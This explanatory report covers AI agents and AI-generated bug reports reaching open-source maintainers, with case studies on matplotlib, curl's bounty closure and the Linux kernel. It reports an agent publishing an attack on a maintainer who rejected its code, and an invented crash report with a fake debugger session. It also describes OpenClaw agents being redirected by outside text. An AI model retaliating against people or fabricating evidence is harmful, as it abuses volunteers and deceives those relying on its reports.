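# AI agents that submit code, bug reports and posts to open-source maintainers

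## How do open-source projects take in outside work, and what changes when an agent sends it?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Much of it depends on a handful of maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what enters a project and keep it working. Most projects also accept code and bug reports from people the maintainers have never met. Since 2024, AI has produced a growing share of both. Some of this work comes from people who use AI as a tool, and some comes from AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks each action, such as running a command or posting a comment, and the software carries it out. Maintainers first had to sort through false bug reports, and later through larger numbers of accurate ones, along with a stream of poor code. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a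 Python library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code.

### From pull request to merge

Outside code usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge into the project or close. Suppose a matplotlib user finds that a plotting function crashes on an empty list. Matplotlib keeps its code on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects. The user copies the code to her own account there, fixes her copy and opens a pull request. The pull request's page shows the maintainers her description, a comment thread, every line she changed and the results of automated checks (described in GitHub's *About pull requests*).

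Those checks run before anyone needs to read the code. They include simple checks on formatting and spelling, as well as the project's test suite, which is a large set of small programs that compare what the software does with what it should do. Under Matplotlib's *Pull request guidelines*, a change should pass the tests before it is added to the project, and should include new tests.

Matplotlib's reviewers then check whether the fix or feature is reasonable, which depends on what the project is for and what the maintainers are willing to look after for years. Next they check coding conventions and documentation. A reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises, and the tests run again, sometimes over several rounds. Two core developers (people with the right to change the main code) must approve any change to the library itself. A documentation change needs only one approval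 and is judged by whether it improves on the existing text. If a code change has one favourable review and no second reviewer comes forward, a core developer can announce it to the others and merge it if nobody asks for another look within a week. That exception suggests that reviewers are scarce, which is also why Matplotlib asks contributors for patience.

In the end, a maintainer merges the pull request or closes it. Merging creates more work in the long run, since the maintainers will have to repair the code when it breaks, even if its author has left.

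Automated tests catch only part of what goes wrong. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, had opened in reasonably popular GitHub projects. Maintainers merged 71% of them. The researchers then looked for the main reason for rejection in 600 of the rest. Failed tests or builds accounted for 17%. Another 23% duplicated work in other pull requests, which only someone familiar with those pull requests would notice. The largest group, 38%, closed without any meaningful human response. The 71% should not be read as the success rate of agents sent by strangers, because the project's own developers were evidently directing the agent in some cases. One reviewer, for example, told Copilot to fix the merge conflicts or close the pull request.

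### Why maintainers answer strangers

Users hit bugs in conditions that the maintainers never see. Some outsiders also know things the maintainers don't, and Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* invites specialists in visualisation, statistics or technical writing even if they haven't used the library much. Volunteers leave, so a project that turns newcomers away will eventually run out of people. Matplotlib holds a monthly meeting for new contributors and keeps a private chat room where they can ask basic questions before anyone reviews their work.

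Maintainers use the label "good first issue" to help bring in new contributors. An issue is a public entry in a project's tracker that describes a bug or a requested change, and maintainers put this label on a few that are well documented, not urgent, and solvable without deep knowledge of the code. A maintainer could often fix one of these in less time than it takes to write it up and coach a beginner through it. Matplotlib offers them in the hope that the people who solve them will stay, so its maintainers close AI-generated pull requests that answer them. An agent can submit good code for one of these issues, but the project then gets a small improvement without gaining a contributor, and a beginner can no longer use that issue to learn.

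### From security report to fix

A security report is a claim that the software has a flaw an attacker could use. It follows a different process, which starts in private because a public issue would reveal the flaw to attackers before users had a fix. The reporter writes to a security address, or fills in a form on GitHub or a specialist platform such as HackerOne.

A maintainer then triages the report, deciding whether it is true, how serious it is and what to do about it. Suppose the report describes a malformed image file that makes a library write outside its own memory. The maintainer checks that the function exists and behaves as described, builds the affected version and tries the file. If the program crashes, the maintainer still has to work out whether an attacker could get such a file to a real user and gain anything from the crash. Many real bugs are worth fixing but turn out at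 this point not to be vulnerabilities.

If the flaw is real, the maintainers write and test a fix in private and agree with the reporter on a publication date. They usually get the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Then they release the corrected version with an advisory listing the versions users should replace, and they normally credit the reporter. If the claim is false, a maintainer closes the report, ideally with an explanation.

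Automated tests run on a pull request before a person reviews it. A security report is mostly prose, which no comparable tool can check, so someone with expert knowledge has to do the first check. Ignoring a report is risky because, if it is true, every user stays exposed and the reporter may eventually publish it.

Some projects add a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting security flaws, usually more for the more serious ones. They pay only for confirmed flaws reported privately, not for the hours a reporter spent looking. The bounty also doesn't compensate maintainers for handling reports that turn out to be wrong. This arrangement works as long as a plausible report takes real effort to produce. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a bounty on these terms until false AI reports helped to end it.

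### Three degrees of human involvement

Public argument about "AI contributions" tends to run together three situations that differ in what the human did.

Some people use AI to find a bug or draft a fix, then check the result, make sure they understand it and take responsibility for it. Others paste in a model's output without reading it properly. Both are AI-assisted contributions, in the sense that a person chose to send them. An unattended agent acts in public for hours or days without a person approving each action. Its operator, the person who set it up and can stop it, may learn of a particular pull request only afterwards, or never.

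Matplotlib's current rules on AI follow these lines closely. Contributors may use AI to understand the existing code, get ideas for a solution, or translate and proofread their comments. They may not submit output they do not fully understand or have not verified. Outside agents and bots may not open issues or pull requests, or post comments.

The three kinds of sender differ in how they can respond when a maintainer replies. Someone who understands the change can defend it, or see the objection and withdraw, while someone who pasted it in can only take the question back to the model. An unattended agent may answer promptly and at length, but no human on the sending side learns from the exchange, which removes most of the reason for a patient review, whatever the quality of the code. The phrase "AI slop" blurs these differences because some people use it for anything made with AI. It is more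 useful as a term for low-quality AI-generated material, which any of the three senders can produce or avoid.

The three cases are better thought of as points on a scale of human attention, with other arrangements in between. For example, an operator might approve each pull request but let the agent write its own comments, or might check on the agent once a day.

Maintainers mostly cannot see the scale of agent activity. A pull request shows an account name, a description and some changed lines, and it looks the same whether a person clicked a button or a program sent the equivalent command. Matplotlib's pull request form asks contributors to disclose their use of AI, which relies on their honesty. Polished, slightly generic prose could come from an agent, from someone who submitted it without reading it, or from a careful programmer who had AI translate a comment from Portuguese. The project's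 maintainers acknowledge this difficulty when they say they will reject low-value contributions "that we believe are AI generated".

Even strong evidence that an agent runs an account does not show how much a human directed it. The account behind the matplotlib incident had a row of crustacean emoji on its profile, which are common among users of the agent software OpenClaw, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, concluded that it was running on OpenClaw. He thought such an agent might act this way unprompted, but noted that commenters elsewhere doubted this and that an operator can easily instruct an agent to do so while staying in full control.

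### How an OpenClaw agent works

OpenClaw is free software for running a personal AI agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025 under another name. The operator installs it on a laptop or a rented server and connects it to an AI model, typically one run by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The operator then gives it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

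In a comparison of agent platforms, *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop at the centre of OpenClaw. OpenClaw sends the model a block of text containing the instruction and some background files. The model returns either a message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. OpenClaw runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything to the model again. This continues until the model has finished the task or the operator steps in. By default, OpenClaw does not limit the number of rounds.

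OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page lists the background files, which are plain text. SOUL.md, the personality file, sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, and a separate dated file holds each day's log. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so any character that seems to continue comes from text the software has loaded again. The agent can also rewrite that text. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the standard personality file, includes the instruction "Have opinions". It ends with a statement that the file "is yours to evolve" and a request to tell the user about any change.

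Unlike a chatbot with tools, an agent like this can start without a message. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from an academic research group, lists three triggers: an incoming message, a "heartbeat" at regular intervals, and a scheduled task. In spring 2026, the heartbeat came every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page. It prompted the model to read a short checklist and act on it, and OpenClaw sent no chat message about the result unless the operator changed the settings. The developers have since turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page. A standard new installation still runs a check every 30 minutes, but it now sends the result to the owner as a direct message.

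The agent reaches GitHub through the command line. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* lets the model run shell commands, which run on the host machine unless a sandbox, an isolated environment, is active. OpenClaw's documentation warns that sandboxing is off by default. GitHub offers a command-line program that can do most of what its website does, so an agent on a machine with a GitHub login can act as that account. Suppose the operator writes one sentence scheduling a daily task to find a beginner's issue in some Python project and fix it. With no further instructions, the model searches for open issues, copies a repository, edits a file, runs the tests and opens a pull request. On a later run, it finds a maintainer's comment and replies.

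That comment also becomes part of the text the model works from. Li and colleagues point out that OpenClaw doesn't firmly separate its operator's instructions from outside material, so a stranger's words can redirect it. They treat this mainly as an opening for attackers, but it also means that a maintainer's ordinary rejection can affect the agent in ways its operator didn't choose.

OpenClaw has two kinds of restraint. The first is a software check. According to its *Exec approvals* page, a command runs on the host only if the general policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where the operator wants this step, a human approves it. Li and colleagues, citing a security assessment by Microsoft, report that most users set approvals to "allow always" for convenience. The second is advice in the personality file. An apparently older copy of the *SOUL.md template* has the line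 "When in doubt, ask before acting externally". The current one has an instruction to check before public actions "nobody asked for". Both lines are only text, and the model may weigh them badly. The newer one also leaves a gap for open source, because an operator who tells an agent to contribute to projects has arguably asked for every pull request and comment that follows.

The software spread very fast. When Steinberger announced its present name on OpenClaw's blog at the end of January 2026, it had over 100,000 GitHub stars, the public bookmarks that users give to projects they like. By 3 March it had 250,829, which made it the most-starred software project on the site by Li and colleagues' count. Stars measure interest, but they don't show how many agents were running or how many had a GitHub account. The attention also brought more work for OpenClaw's own maintainers. Steinberger was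 already recruiting help with what he called an "insane influx" of pull requests and issues, and in *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 16,859 new pull requests to the project in March alone.

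## Why did false AI bug reports end curl's bug bounty?

Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, opened the project's bug bounty in April 2019. HackerOne hosted it, and a pooled fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid for it. The bounty worked well for about five years. Over the next two, false reports became much easier to write but no easier to check, and the programme stopped on 31 January 2026. In his closing announcement, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards.

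### The first complaints

Bounties have always attracted people who run a scanner over some code and send in whatever it flags. In January 2024, Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that this had never troubled curl much because the bad reports were easy to recognise. Of the 415 reports received by then, the team had confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities and classed 77 as ordinary bugs or something similar. Most of the remaining two-thirds had been quick to reject. He now worried about reports written with language models, because a false report that looks competent takes longer to dismiss.

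Stenberg gave two examples. In autumn 2023, a reporter claimed that details of a serious, still unpublished curl flaw had leaked online. The reporter mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and the text jumbled together facts from older flaws, so the team closed the report quickly. The second report, from 28 December 2023, described a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The report was tidy and detailed, included a proposed fix, and came from someone with a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the flaw. He spent part of the day asking the reporter where it was, then closed the report that afternoon. He couldn't be sure that a model had written the replies, though they showed several signs of it.

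### Inside one false report

On 4 May 2025, HackerOne user evilginx (2025) submitted a more elaborate fake, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, which described a way for a malicious server to crash curl and possibly run code on the user's machine. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web traffic, allows one connection to hold many separate transfers, called streams. The reporter claimed that a server could tell curl that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, and that curl would corrupt its memory while handling the loop.

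The reporter supplied what looked like thorough evidence: a patch that turned a real Python library into the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, and a session from gdb, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The session showed curl crashing inside a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, with the value `0x4141414141414141` in one of the processor's registers. The code for the letter A is 41, and the malicious server was supposed to send long runs of that letter. A security engineer would read the value as a sign that the attacker's data had reached somewhere it should never be.

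In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for an October 2026 talk, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the whole report was made up. The function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and someone or something invented the debugger session and the register contents.

The text contains hints of fraud for a reader who already suspects it. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", which suits a set of instructions better than a record of what the reporter saw. The patch also has a file identifier beginning `1a2b3c4`, where the real tool would print one that looks random. Stenberg missed the fraud at first. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he told the audience at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference in Brussels, that he had been a little inexperienced and had wasted "far too much time" on it.

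Searching curl's code for the function takes seconds, but a maintainer can't reject the report just because the search finds nothing. The name begins with "ngtcp2", a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so a careful maintainer would search there too. The reporter might also have got the name wrong while describing a real crash. The next step is to try the attack, which means building curl with HTTP/3 support, patching the Python library, starting the server and watching for a crash. If nothing crashes, the cause could be a different version or compiler setting, so the maintainer writes back to ask. Stenberg described replies that apologise for a misunderstanding and carry on, so that the maintainer ends up talking to a bot through a human proxy.

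A reporter can prove that a bug is real with one working demonstration, but a maintainer who gets a false report has to rule out each way it might still be true. Stenberg estimates that curl runs in up to 30 billion installations, so mistakenly dismissing a real bug could do great harm.

Research on ordinary bug reports shows a similar pattern. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 public bug reports from 101 projects, using language models to classify them and people to check disagreements. Reports with AI involvement tended to include more of the information maintainers ask for, but were not necessarily more likely to be valid. Maintainers rejected 24% of AI-generated reproducers (the steps or programs meant to trigger a bug), compared with 5% of others. A complete, well-organised report is now weaker evidence that its sender has done the work.

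### What the reports cost, and how far AI explains the decline

In *Death by a thousand slops*, published in July 2025, Stenberg (2025) began to discuss ending the rewards. Curl's security team had seven members, and Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four of them for 30 minutes to three hours each. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work per report, and eight reports had arrived in the previous week. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so a single bad report could use up all of a volunteer's time for the week. These figures are rough because the team doesn't log its hours.

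Meanwhile, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from somewhat above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. The team therefore had to read more than twenty reports on average to find one vulnerability, up from six or seven.

Obvious AI slop accounts for only part of that fall. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, published a breakdown of the year's first 32 reports. Two were confirmed vulnerabilities, ten were ordinary bugs and six were AI slop, by which he means AI-generated reports that describe no real problem. Without those six, the confirmed rate would still have been only 8%, about half its earlier level. The sample is small, but his July figures look similar, with slop at about 20% of the year's submissions and genuine vulnerabilities at about 5%.

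Stenberg offered several explanations for the rest. He suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, and that they hid it better. Researchers may also have found the easier flaws in the programme's first five years. He also thought more reporters were acting in bad faith, arguing at length that a trivial finding was critical while showing no interest in helping fix it. The first explanation would make AI responsible for most of the decline, but nobody can check it.

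The bounty was still finding real vulnerabilities near the end. Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities by July 2025, and the team confirmed six more before he announced the closure. He accepted that some skilled researchers might lose interest without the money.

### The countermeasures

Curl first responded with a disclosure rule. In December 2024, Stenberg (2024), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2024*, told readers that bounty reporters now had to reveal any use of AI to generate a report. He expected no effect, but wanted a rule he could point to. In a May 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he announced a compulsory question about AI use on the submission form and warned that anyone who answered yes would face follow-up questions to prove "actual intelligence". He later told the FOSDEM audience that this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting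 it. Admitting AI use brought extra scrutiny, and lying about it had no consequences unless the team could prove the lie. Even a truthful answer was of limited use, because Stenberg did not object to reporters using AI to translate or phrase a real finding.

The same May post announced instant bans for anyone whose report the team judged to be AI slop, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but this matters only to people who have built up a score and want to keep it. A reputation filter would not have stopped every bad report either, since the person who submitted the December 2023 report had a respectable record.

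Public ridicule worked somewhat better. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a list Stenberg keeps under the username bagder, had 36 entries by late November 2025, each with its title and report number. He told the FOSDEM audience that shaming had worked to some degree, though not enough. It probably deters people with a professional reputation to protect, but it has less effect on someone using a throwaway account, or on the many reporters who, in Stenberg's view, sincerely believed they were helping because a chatbot had told them the flaw was real.

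Stenberg suspected that reporters labelled every report critical because the top reward was $10,000. He preferred dropping the rewards to charging people for submissions, though he had said in July that dropping them might not stop the flood of reports. On 4 February 2026, four days after the bounty closed, he posted that, judging by early data, the change "may not make much difference". Three weeks later, he reported in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) that the number of incoming reports had fallen substantially. But curl had moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub when it dropped the rewards, and he acknowledged that some senders might not have found the new address yet.

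GitHub's reporting system also suited the team badly. For example, curl couldn't use it to publish rejected reports or label them as slop, which the project wanted to do for transparency and for its statistics. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. The number of reports later rose well past its 2025 level, although by then most were of good quality, so the team's workload did not stay lower. Ending the bounty may have reduced false reports, but AI models also improved during those months, and nobody has separated the two effects.

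### Why curl and not Ruby or Rails?

HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that ran public, paying bug bounties on its platform. Over the four quarters before curl ended its bounty, its report volume rose sharply. Volume at the other projects, which included Ruby, Rails and Node.js, stayed mostly flat or declined slightly.

Stenberg thought the prospect of payment explained much of curl's trouble. The other projects also paid, so payment alone can't explain why curl's trouble was worse, and he did not settle on an exact reason.

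One possible reason is that curl is written in C, which lets programmers make memory errors that many newer languages prevent. Five of the 36 titles on Stenberg's list mention `strcpy`, a C function for copying text that is known for causing buffer overflows. A chatbot that has to find something wrong can point to any use of `strcpy`, even where the surrounding code makes it safe. But Ruby's own interpreter is also largely C, and Ruby saw no similar rise. Curl's fame and the publicity Stenberg's complaints attracted may also have contributed, but there is no direct evidence for either.

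The comparison also counts only how many reports arrived, so it could miss a project whose reports got worse but not more numerous. Some projects may also have received fewer reports because they filtered their reporters. Before its own bounty stopped in 2026, Node.js announced a minimum score for reporters on Signal, HackerOne's measure of how accurate someone's past reports were. If that rule was in force during the period HackerOne examined, it would have reduced the number of reports.

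Curl's experience in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what a typical project saw that year. Liu and colleagues likewise found AI involvement in only 0.7% of public bug reports in 2024, rising to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Their data exclude AI use that left no trace in the discussion and private security reports, the kind that overwhelmed curl. Projects without a bounty can also attract bad reports. A member of the FOSDEM audience told Stenberg that their project had never offered one but had still seen a 600% increase.

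### What other bounty programmes did in 2026

Apache Log4j, a widely used Java library for recording what a program does, had a similar surge in reports about a year after curl's decline began. Its bounty ran on a different platform, YesWeHack, and was funded by the Sovereign Tech Resilience programme. According to *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, by the Log4j maintainer ppkarwasz, the project received 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025, which led to three published vulnerabilities. It then received 17 in December, 20 in January and 13 in February, on average about nine times the earlier monthly rate. Nearly all the recent reports were AI-generated, and perhaps one in twenty described even a minor real problem.

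Apache Log4j's *log4j bug bounty program* page rules out rewards for reports that the team can't reproduce, but the maintainers still have to try to reproduce them. One maintainer decided to spend no more than 20% of his Log4j time on such reports and to let questionable ones wait for weeks or months.

Other programmes had trouble from about March. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks that month, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing and storage software, suspended its bounty payments because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. The Apache Software Foundation, Log4j's parent organisation, stopped accepting reports through the bounty platform huntr.com. The foundation wrote in its notice,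 *huntr.com discontinued*, that the volume of reports had "exploded" while the quality "imploded", and wondered whether closures elsewhere had sent more reporters its way.

Large companies had the problem too. In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty, citing a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google was not giving up on bounties in general. Earlier in the year, SecurityWeek reported that Google expected its total rewards for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million paid in 2025, even though individual payments might fall.

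Some programmes closed for other reasons. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused new submissions on 27 March. HackerOne (2026) explained that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. A backlog like that can build up even when every report is accurate. Node.js then lost its bounty because the same fund had paid for it. The decision was not the project's own, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Blaming AI slop for every closure in 2026 would therefore overstate the damage that false reports did.

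### People with chatbots, or unattended agents?

The evidence from curl points mainly to people using chatbots. One reporter volunteered that he had used Bard. In December 2024, someone sent bug reports to at least twelve widely used projects on GitHub, including curl, and accidentally pasted a ChatGPT conversation into some of them. The person had asked ChatGPT for the major bug in some code. ChatGPT made up a plausible one, and the person then told it to write a bug report and "make it sound extremely major". GitHub removed the account within four hours.

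Stenberg doesn't identify any unattended agent in his accounts of the period before the closure. The first version of OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, so it can't have contributed much to that year's collapse in the confirmed rate. Other software could already send reports automatically, so an unattended program may have sent some of the reports curl received, but no one has shown that this happened.

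By March 2026, maintainers were telling reporters that agents were also sending bug reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) blamed OpenClaw for making the problem worse. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and said that some were now getting hundreds at once. He had noticed that many senders could not answer basic questions about the flaws they reported. Those senders could have been running agents and never seen the reports, or they could have pasted in a chatbot's answer. Google's description of its submissions as "automated" is equally ambiguous, since it could mean a person running a script or an agent acting unsupervised.

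## Why did accurate AI bug reports increase the load?

After curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, it received reports faster than before, and most of them were accurate. In late April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the recent rate at about double that of 2025. His team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, up from less than 5% the year before. He thought almost every reporter had used AI, judging by the wording and the amount of detail.

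Curl received more reports, and a larger share of them were confirmed, so the two increases multiplied. If curl received 100 reports in some period of 2025, a confirmed rate of 5% would have given the team five vulnerabilities to fix. In a period of the same length in spring 2026, it would have received about 200 reports, and a 15% rate would have meant 30 vulnerabilities, six times as many. The true ratio is probably higher because the 2025 rate was below 5%. The team also had to answer the other 170 reports, up from 95.

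The number of published flaws rose too. In late May, Stenberg expected curl's CVE count for the year to pass 30 before the end of June, compared with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities over the nearly seven years that the bounty ran.

### The work that follows a true report

After a maintainer confirms that a report is accurate, the flaw still needs a patch and an advisory, whereas a false report needs no further work. By May, Stenberg was spending most of his days working through reports. For each flaw, he also had to find which earlier change had introduced it. The curl project then has to add the fixes to three older branches that it keeps secure, which meant 43 patches for the December release alone.

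AI has made it easier to check whether a report is true. Reporters now often include a working reproducer, which a maintainer can run to see the problem. That was impossible with the invented HTTP/3 crash of 2025. A reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce, and now takes "a prompt or two" (Stenberg 2026, *ignore the slop*). But the reports are also hundreds of lines long and repetitive, and Stenberg would like the human sender to put a short explanation at the top.

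Seven reports arrived in the week to 11 April 2026, and the team confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to that day's issue of Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week*. Others were ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Even an expert can find it difficult to tell a vulnerability from a bug. A week later, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then changed his mind and classed it as a bug.

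### From one report a day to ten

On 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, curl received 18 security reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many would have arrived over two months, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026. By the end of the month, the average was more than one a day. The team tried to keep up because it could not tell when the next such day would come, and Stenberg found the growing list of unexamined security problems mentally draining. He already usually worked 50 hours a week. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours, and he considered cutting them.

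Confirmed flaws piled up between releases. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 5 June 2026 reported 13 waiting for publication, already a record for a single release, and a week later there were 18. The release of 14 October fixed 22. The curl project released it a few weeks early because of one "rather significant flaw" (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

The busiest stretch so far began in mid-October. Stenberg had set aside a Saturday to catch up, but about ten new reports a day arrived that weekend and in the days after. Ten days after the previous release, *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 reported 13 confirmed vulnerabilities for the next one.

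Most of these flaws were minor. When Stenberg wrote about the pressure in May, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The team was therefore doing a lot of urgent work on flaws that were unlikely to hurt anyone, but it had to do some of that work to find out which flaws were minor.

### Can a project ignore the reports?

Opponents of AI often tell Stenberg to ignore AI-generated bug reports. They object to the technology on ethical grounds, call anything made with it slop, and don't want "big AI" to control projects like his. Stenberg accepts that people may object to AI, but he rejects the advice. Attackers can exploit a flaw however it was found, so ignoring a proven vulnerability leaves curl's users exposed. He also rejects the word "slop" because it implies bad or misleading content, and these reports are typically correct. He wrote in October that made-up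 reports had practically disappeared since spring.

Open-source software normally comes without guarantees, so no law obliges curl to fix anything. Stenberg's other reasons for fixing flaws are the project's reputation and the paid support contracts that some of its developers, including him, have with customers. Refusing to record minor flaws wouldn't work either, because the CVE programme has an appeals process. If curl declines to give a real vulnerability a number, somebody else will.

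This is a convincing reason not to ignore a demonstrated flaw, but a less convincing reason to treat every report as urgent, and curl has become stricter. Stenberg now tries to reject more reports as harmless to users and existing applications. Some combine curl's options in sequences that nobody is likely to use. Others describe a failure that happens every time, so any programmer who wrote such code would notice at once. Still, somebody has to read each report before rejecting it, and a volunteer project with no paying customers has the same duty to its users but less money to meet it.

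### Handling minor flaws in public

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced a larger change on 20 October. From 26 October, reporters had to file low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues, and only high- or critical-severity ones would stay private on HackerOne. Reporters who were unsure could still start on HackerOne, and the team would tell them if the report belonged in public. In recent years, the team had quickly rated more than 90% of submissions below high severity, so the rule moved nearly all reports into the open.

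Stenberg hoped that handling reports in public would let more people share the work of assessing claims, checking fixes and writing advisories, though he didn't expect each report to take less effort. He had also noticed that whenever curl published a batch of fixes, researchers ran their AI tools over them to look for omissions and similar mistakes elsewhere. With public handling, they might do this before the release.

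The drawback is that attackers also see a minor flaw before most users have the fix. Stenberg called this unfortunate and unavoidable, and kept serious flaws private for that reason. The scheme depends on reporters judging severity correctly to choose the right channel, and they often misjudge it. When they do, they almost always overstate it, so minor flaws tend to end up in the private channel, which does little harm.

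The first results are mixed. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 that curl had received eight reports that week and confirmed none. Downgrading a claim to a bug had become very easy because the issue was already in the public tracker and could stay there. Volunteers were picking up such issues and submitting fixes. By then, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and Stenberg thought the new public issues gave newcomers more places to start. Those issues can't fully explain the record, because he had reported a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests before the policy began, and curl had already capped how many each contributor could have open. He was also spending more time on review.

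According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, curl had 19 vulnerabilities ready to announce with its release four days later. That was only six more than on 24 October, so the pace of confirmed flaws had clearly slowed, though the stricter standard for low severity must account for some of this. Stenberg still described the number of reports as quite large and found them harder to count now that most arrived on GitHub.

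### Duplicate reports and the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel went through the same reversal on a larger scale. Willy Tarreau, who helps run the kernel's private security list, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) in April that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to perhaps ten a week, an increase Tarreau blamed on AI slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. The team had to bring in more maintainers.

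Tarreau also said that every day two people were reporting the same bug, possibly after using slightly different tools, and that this had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, complained in his May announcement of a test version that the "enormous duplication" had helped make the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (GamingOnLinux, 2026).

A private list makes duplicates worse. Reporters can't search it for earlier reports, as they could on a public list, so each believes the finding is new. The maintainers have to recognise that two long reports in different words describe the same flaw, then answer both people.

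Duplicate reports also weaken the case for secrecy. An embargo, the agreed silence while maintainers prepare a fix, protects users only until attackers find the flaw. If several researchers found it with AI on the same day, an attacker probably could too, and the embargo mainly delays the fix. Tarreau (2026) drafted a rule on this basis in *Documentation*, a change to the kernel's instructions for reporters. Under the rule, which is now in the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat it as public but must not publish the reproducer.

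Other maintainers had similar ideas. In April, Jeremy Stanley wrote on an open-source security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume others could easily find anything a language model had found, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied with a list of projects that seemed to agree, including those behind three widely used DNS servers, the programs that translate domain names into numerical addresses.

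Curl and the kernel therefore both moved some reports into the open, but curl decides which ones by how serious the flaw is, and the kernel by how someone found it. Under the kernel's rule, almost nothing sent to curl would stay private, because Stenberg found signs of AI in all of the hundreds of reports he received in the months before October. The kernel's rule follows more directly from the evidence about duplicates, but it is riskier when only one researcher has found a serious flaw, because attackers may first learn of the flaw from the public report.

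The kernel's developers have since added detail to limit that risk. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes instructions that Torvalds merged shortly before December. The fix goes to a public list, where other developers and automated tests can check it, and its description leaves out how to exploit the bug. The report and reproducer go privately to the maintainers. A new reporter must send one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. Reporters who leave questions unanswered for more than seven days can expect the team to drop the report.

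The number of fixes gives some idea of the work involved. Linux versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 flaws with CVE numbers per release. Version 7.0 passed 1,000 and version 7.2 passed 1,500, according to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report on figures from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. Many of the fixed flaws were old, so the rise doesn't mean Linux became three times as dangerous. The kernel team also assigns CVE numbers broadly, to any fix for a weakness that could affect confidentiality, integrity or availability.

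Even so, the people who run Linux machines have to deal with the results. In July, the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, responded that reviewing and patching each one separately was becoming impractical (SC Media, *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs*, 2026). He suggested updating every machine weekly as one alternative, but acknowledged that this would be hard for large organisations with slow testing.

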